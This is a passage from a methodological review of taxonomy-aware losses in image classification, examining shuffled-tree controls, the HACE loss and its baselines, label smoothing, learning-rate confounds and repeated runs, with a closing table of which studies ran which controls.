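Changing the objective raised the mean in the last column by 0.041 to 0.049, while changing the geometry raised it by at most 0.010 and lowered it slightly in one case. In a separate test on NABirds, an almost flat space did slightly better than a curved one, and stronger curvature lowered the score further. When a hyperbolic method shows a gain, it is therefore worth checking whether its Euclidean version has the same objective.

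The contrastive objective also lowered class-level mAP by 0.10 to 0.25. Photographs of the same species count as misses at the higher levels, so part of the objective's advantage at those levels may come from ranking these photographs lower.

Both objectives use the correct tree, so this experiment does not test whether the tree's meaning matters. Shi tested that separately on NABirds with a shuffled tree, using the contrastive objective in Euclidean space. The shuffled tree kept the number of classes in each parent group and the number of parent groups in each supergroup.

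| Labels used in training | Training epochs | Class mAP | Parent mAP | Supergroup mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaf classes only | 5 | 0.6717 | 0.1901 | 0.4231 |
| leaf classes and parent groups | 47 | 0.6178 | 0.2441 | 0.4407 |
| full true tree | 119 | 0.5459 | 0.2408 | 0.5391 |
| full shuffled tree | 2 | 0.5874 | 0.1559 | 0.2881 |

The true tree beat the shuffled one by 0.0849 at the parent level and 0.2510 at the supergroup level, and the difference had the same sign in all three runs. This is good evidence that the grouping matters for the feature space. As with the random bird groups, part of the gap comes from the shuffled tree making results worse. Compared with training on leaf classes only, the shuffled tree lowered supergroup mAP by 0.135, while the true tree raised it by 0.116.

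Class-level mAP fell from 0.6717 to 0.5459 with the true tree and two thirds as far with the shuffled tree, so much of the drop may be unrelated to the meaning of the tree. One likely cause is that, with either tree, the leaf classes have only a seventh of the total weight in the training loss.

The difference in training length makes both comparisons less certain. Shi chose the number of epochs separately for each tree on development data, which led to 2 for the shuffled tree and 119 for the true one. Stopping early is reasonable if further training on a meaningless tree makes the features worse, but it mixes the effect of the tree with that of training time. Shi also used only one permutation, which left 15 parent groups in their original supergroup. Training with several shuffled trees, each over the same range of epochs as the true tree, would resolve both problems.

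### HACE and its baselines

Chan and colleagues report large accuracy gains for HACE, the loss that adds probabilities up the tree and spreads the target over the true class's ancestors. They trained six network designs from scratch on CIFAR-100, aircraft photographs and NABirds. Networks trained with HACE were more accurate than those trained with ordinary cross-entropy in 15 of the 18 combinations of design and dataset, and the average gain over all 18 was 4.66 points.

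The average depends heavily on a few pairs. The median gain is 2.6 points, and nearly a quarter of the total comes from one pair, ConvNeXt on NABirds, where accuracy rose from 30.35% to 50.74%. Some of the baselines also look poorly trained. With cross-entropy on NABirds, ResNet-50 reached only 59.07%, although the smaller ResNet-34 reached 71.01%. HACE raised ResNet-50's accuracy there by 8.83 points and lowered ResNet-34's by 1.57. All three pairs on which HACE did worse than cross-entropy used ResNet-34, whose cross-entropy baseline was unusually strong on the aircraft and bird datasets.

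Learning rates may explain some of this. To allow for HACE's weaker leaf gradient, Chan and colleagues either multiplied the cross-entropy baseline's learning rate by the dilution *d* or divided HACE's by it. Each published figure is therefore the best of six HACE runs or of four cross-entropy runs. They ran HACE at rates from the standard one up to five times as high, but cross-entropy only at the standard rate and lower ones. On the aircraft data, the best HACE run for every design used at least twice the highest rate tried with cross-entropy.

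Dividing by *d* matches the leaf gradient to the baseline's, but not the whole loss. On the three-level aircraft tree with *d* = 0.2, the weights are 0.2 for the leaf, 0.16 for the family and 0.128 for the manufacturer. Dividing these by 0.2 gives 1, 0.8 and 0.64, so the superclass terms are added to a leaf term that already has the same weight as the baseline's.

The published figures also allow a comparison of the two losses at the same standard rate. On the aircraft dataset, HACE was more accurate than cross-entropy in 16 of 18 such comparisons, by 1.9 points on average. This gain is respectable but much smaller than the average of 6.7 points when each loss uses its best run.

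Chan and colleagues also compared every HACE run on the aircraft with its matched baseline and found an average advantage of 8.83 points over 36 comparisons. Three baseline runs had collapsed, with accuracies of 2.13%, 3.39% and 5.01%, and account for two thirds of the total difference. Without them, the average advantage is 3.31 points. One HACE run also failed, reaching 9.75% against its baseline's 38.67%, and excluding it as well raises the average to 4.3 points. The collapsed runs do not directly affect the 4.66-point average, which uses only the best run for each loss.

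The paper attributes the collapses to instability at reduced learning rates. This explanation does not fit the results for ResNet-34, which collapsed at 0.5 and 0.7 times the standard rate but trained well at 0.2 times and at the full rate. Repeated runs would show whether the collapses happened by chance.

Uniform label smoothing is a useful comparison because it softens the targets without a tree. Accuracy on NABirds was as follows:

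| Network | HACE (%) | Cross-entropy (%) | HACE with smoothing (%) | Cross-entropy with smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.93 | 62.94 | 70.81 | 66.57 |
| ResNet-34 | 69.44 | 71.01 | 73.02 | 72.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.90 | 59.07 | 73.15 | 71.47 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50.74 | 30.35 | 59.49 | 40.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.16 | 27.44 | 17.53 | 23.14 |
| Swin-T | 44.01 | 41.51 | 47.10 | 47.27 |

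Cross-entropy with label smoothing beat unsmoothed HACE on three of the six designs: ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and Swin-T. On ResNet-50, smoothing alone raised the baseline by 12.4 points, more than HACE did. Chan and colleagues argue that label smoothing cannot account for HACE's gains, noting that adding smoothing to HACE usually helps further. When both losses use smoothing, HACE leads on four designs. Its average lead over all six is 3.4 points, but this falls to 0.2 points without ConvNeXt.

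HXE and the soft labels from *Making Better Mistakes* were also baselines in this comparison. On ConvNeXt, all four runs with these losses stayed at 1% or below, so their poor results there reflect failed training rather than a weakness of the losses.

A uniform-smoothing control can match soft labels more exactly. On the toy tree with β = 5, the true class keeps 0.85 of the target. The matched control would also give it 0.85, and about 0.04 to each of the other four classes. Any remaining difference in accuracy would come from how the tree divides the other 0.15.

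### Gains with fixed features

Chan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on frozen DINOv2 features. Compared with cross-entropy, the best HACE classifier raised accuracy from 96.62% to 96.90% on CIFAR-100, from 53.91% to 58.97% on the aircraft dataset, and from 83.50% to 84.96% on NABirds. Because they computed the features once, before training the classifiers, none of this gain can come from a change in the hidden units. A taxonomy loss can therefore raise accuracy without making any hidden unit easier to interpret.

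Even here, the learning rate may explain the gain. At the standard rate, cross-entropy was better on the aircraft (53.91% against 52.71% for the best HACE setting) and on the birds (83.49% against 80.18%). HACE did better only at a higher rate. Cross-entropy's accuracy on the aircraft rose with its learning rate, from 36.33% to 46.09%, 50.36% and 53.91%, and nobody tried a higher rate.

Such large differences suggest that training stopped too early. For a linear classifier on fixed features, cross-entropy has no poor local minima, so with enough training every reasonable learning rate should give a similar accuracy. HACE may just have made more progress before training stopped.

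Other experiments with fixed features found smaller effects. When Lucena trained only the last layer of a network on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, the taxonomy loss raised accuracy from 36.20% to 36.58%. Wang and Paschke replaced an ordinary linear classifier with a tree of linear decisions, without the verbal concepts, and accuracy fell slightly on all three datasets they tested, for example from 94.75% to 94.67% on CIFAR-10.

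The aircraft results at higher levels of the tree do not clearly show a benefit specific to the taxonomy either. With ResNet-50 trained from scratch, HACE's advantage was 10.7 points on the leaf classes, an average of 7.2 on families and 4.2 on manufacturers. A network that improved for any reason would probably do better at all three levels.

### Extra outputs, extra labels and chance

On NABirds, HACE's superclass outputs raise the number of outputs from 555 to 1,011. Training eventually suppresses the superclass outputs, but they might still help early on. Sani and Anand found that extra dimensions in their feature space helped at every level of the tree, so added capacity is a plausible source of improvement. A shuffled tree controls for added capacity because it has as many outputs as the real tree.

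Superclass labels could also contribute to the effect. In an ordinary classifier, they follow from the leaf labels and add no information about a particular picture, though they indicate which classes belong together. In a multimodal model, the superclass names also add training text. He et al. fine-tuned their baseline on the same taxonomic labels, so the regulariser's advantage over it cannot come from the labels. They suspect that fine-tuning on the labels alone can make similar classes harder to tell apart.

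Chance is the simplest explanation to test, but many studies report only one run per setting. Pairing the runs reduces the number of repeats needed. In Shi's main experiment, all four networks in a set began with the same weights and saw the batches in the same order. For regression on CUB, the standard deviation of the mean score between runs was 0.0013 in Euclidean space and 0.0017 in hyperbolic space. The difference between the paired networks varied by only 0.0004, so three pairs were enough to measure a difference of 0.010 fairly precisely.

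None of the shuffled-tree experiments measured single units. Suppose a method is meant to produce superclass units, and the shuffled tree groups cheetahs with buses. If the network develops a unit for that group as readily as for felids, the loss can impose whatever categories the designer chooses. If it develops one only for felids, the method depends on visual similarity, and an ordinary network may already have a similar unit. Scoring the units of the networks trained with the real and shuffled trees on both trees would distinguish these cases.

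### The controls and who has run them

| Control | What it rules out | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| shuffled or random tree | gains from extra loss terms, outputs or softer targets that do not depend on the grouping | Bertinetto and colleagues; Lucena; Shi; He, Liu and Han; Wang and Paschke |
| no tree, alongside the true and shuffled ones | mistaking damage from the shuffled tree for a benefit of the true one | Lucena; Shi; He, Liu and Han |
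| uniform label smoothing | gains from softer targets | Chan and colleagues |
| the same learning rates and training time for each method | gains from tuning or longer training | Shi, for objective and geometry but not for the shuffled tree |
| the same number of trainable parameters | gains from added capacity | Shi |
| the same labels without the regulariser | gains from extra supervision | He and colleagues |
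| fixed features | the assumption that a gain in accuracy requires changes in hidden units | Chan and colleagues; Lucena; Wang and Paschke |
| scoring the shuffled network on the true tree | differences caused by changing the measure | Shi |
| re-ranking an ordinary network's predictions | gains in mistake severity that need no retraining | Karthik and colleagues; Garg and colleagues |
| repeated training runs | chance | Shi (3); Lucena (up to 10); Leavitt and Morcos (20) |
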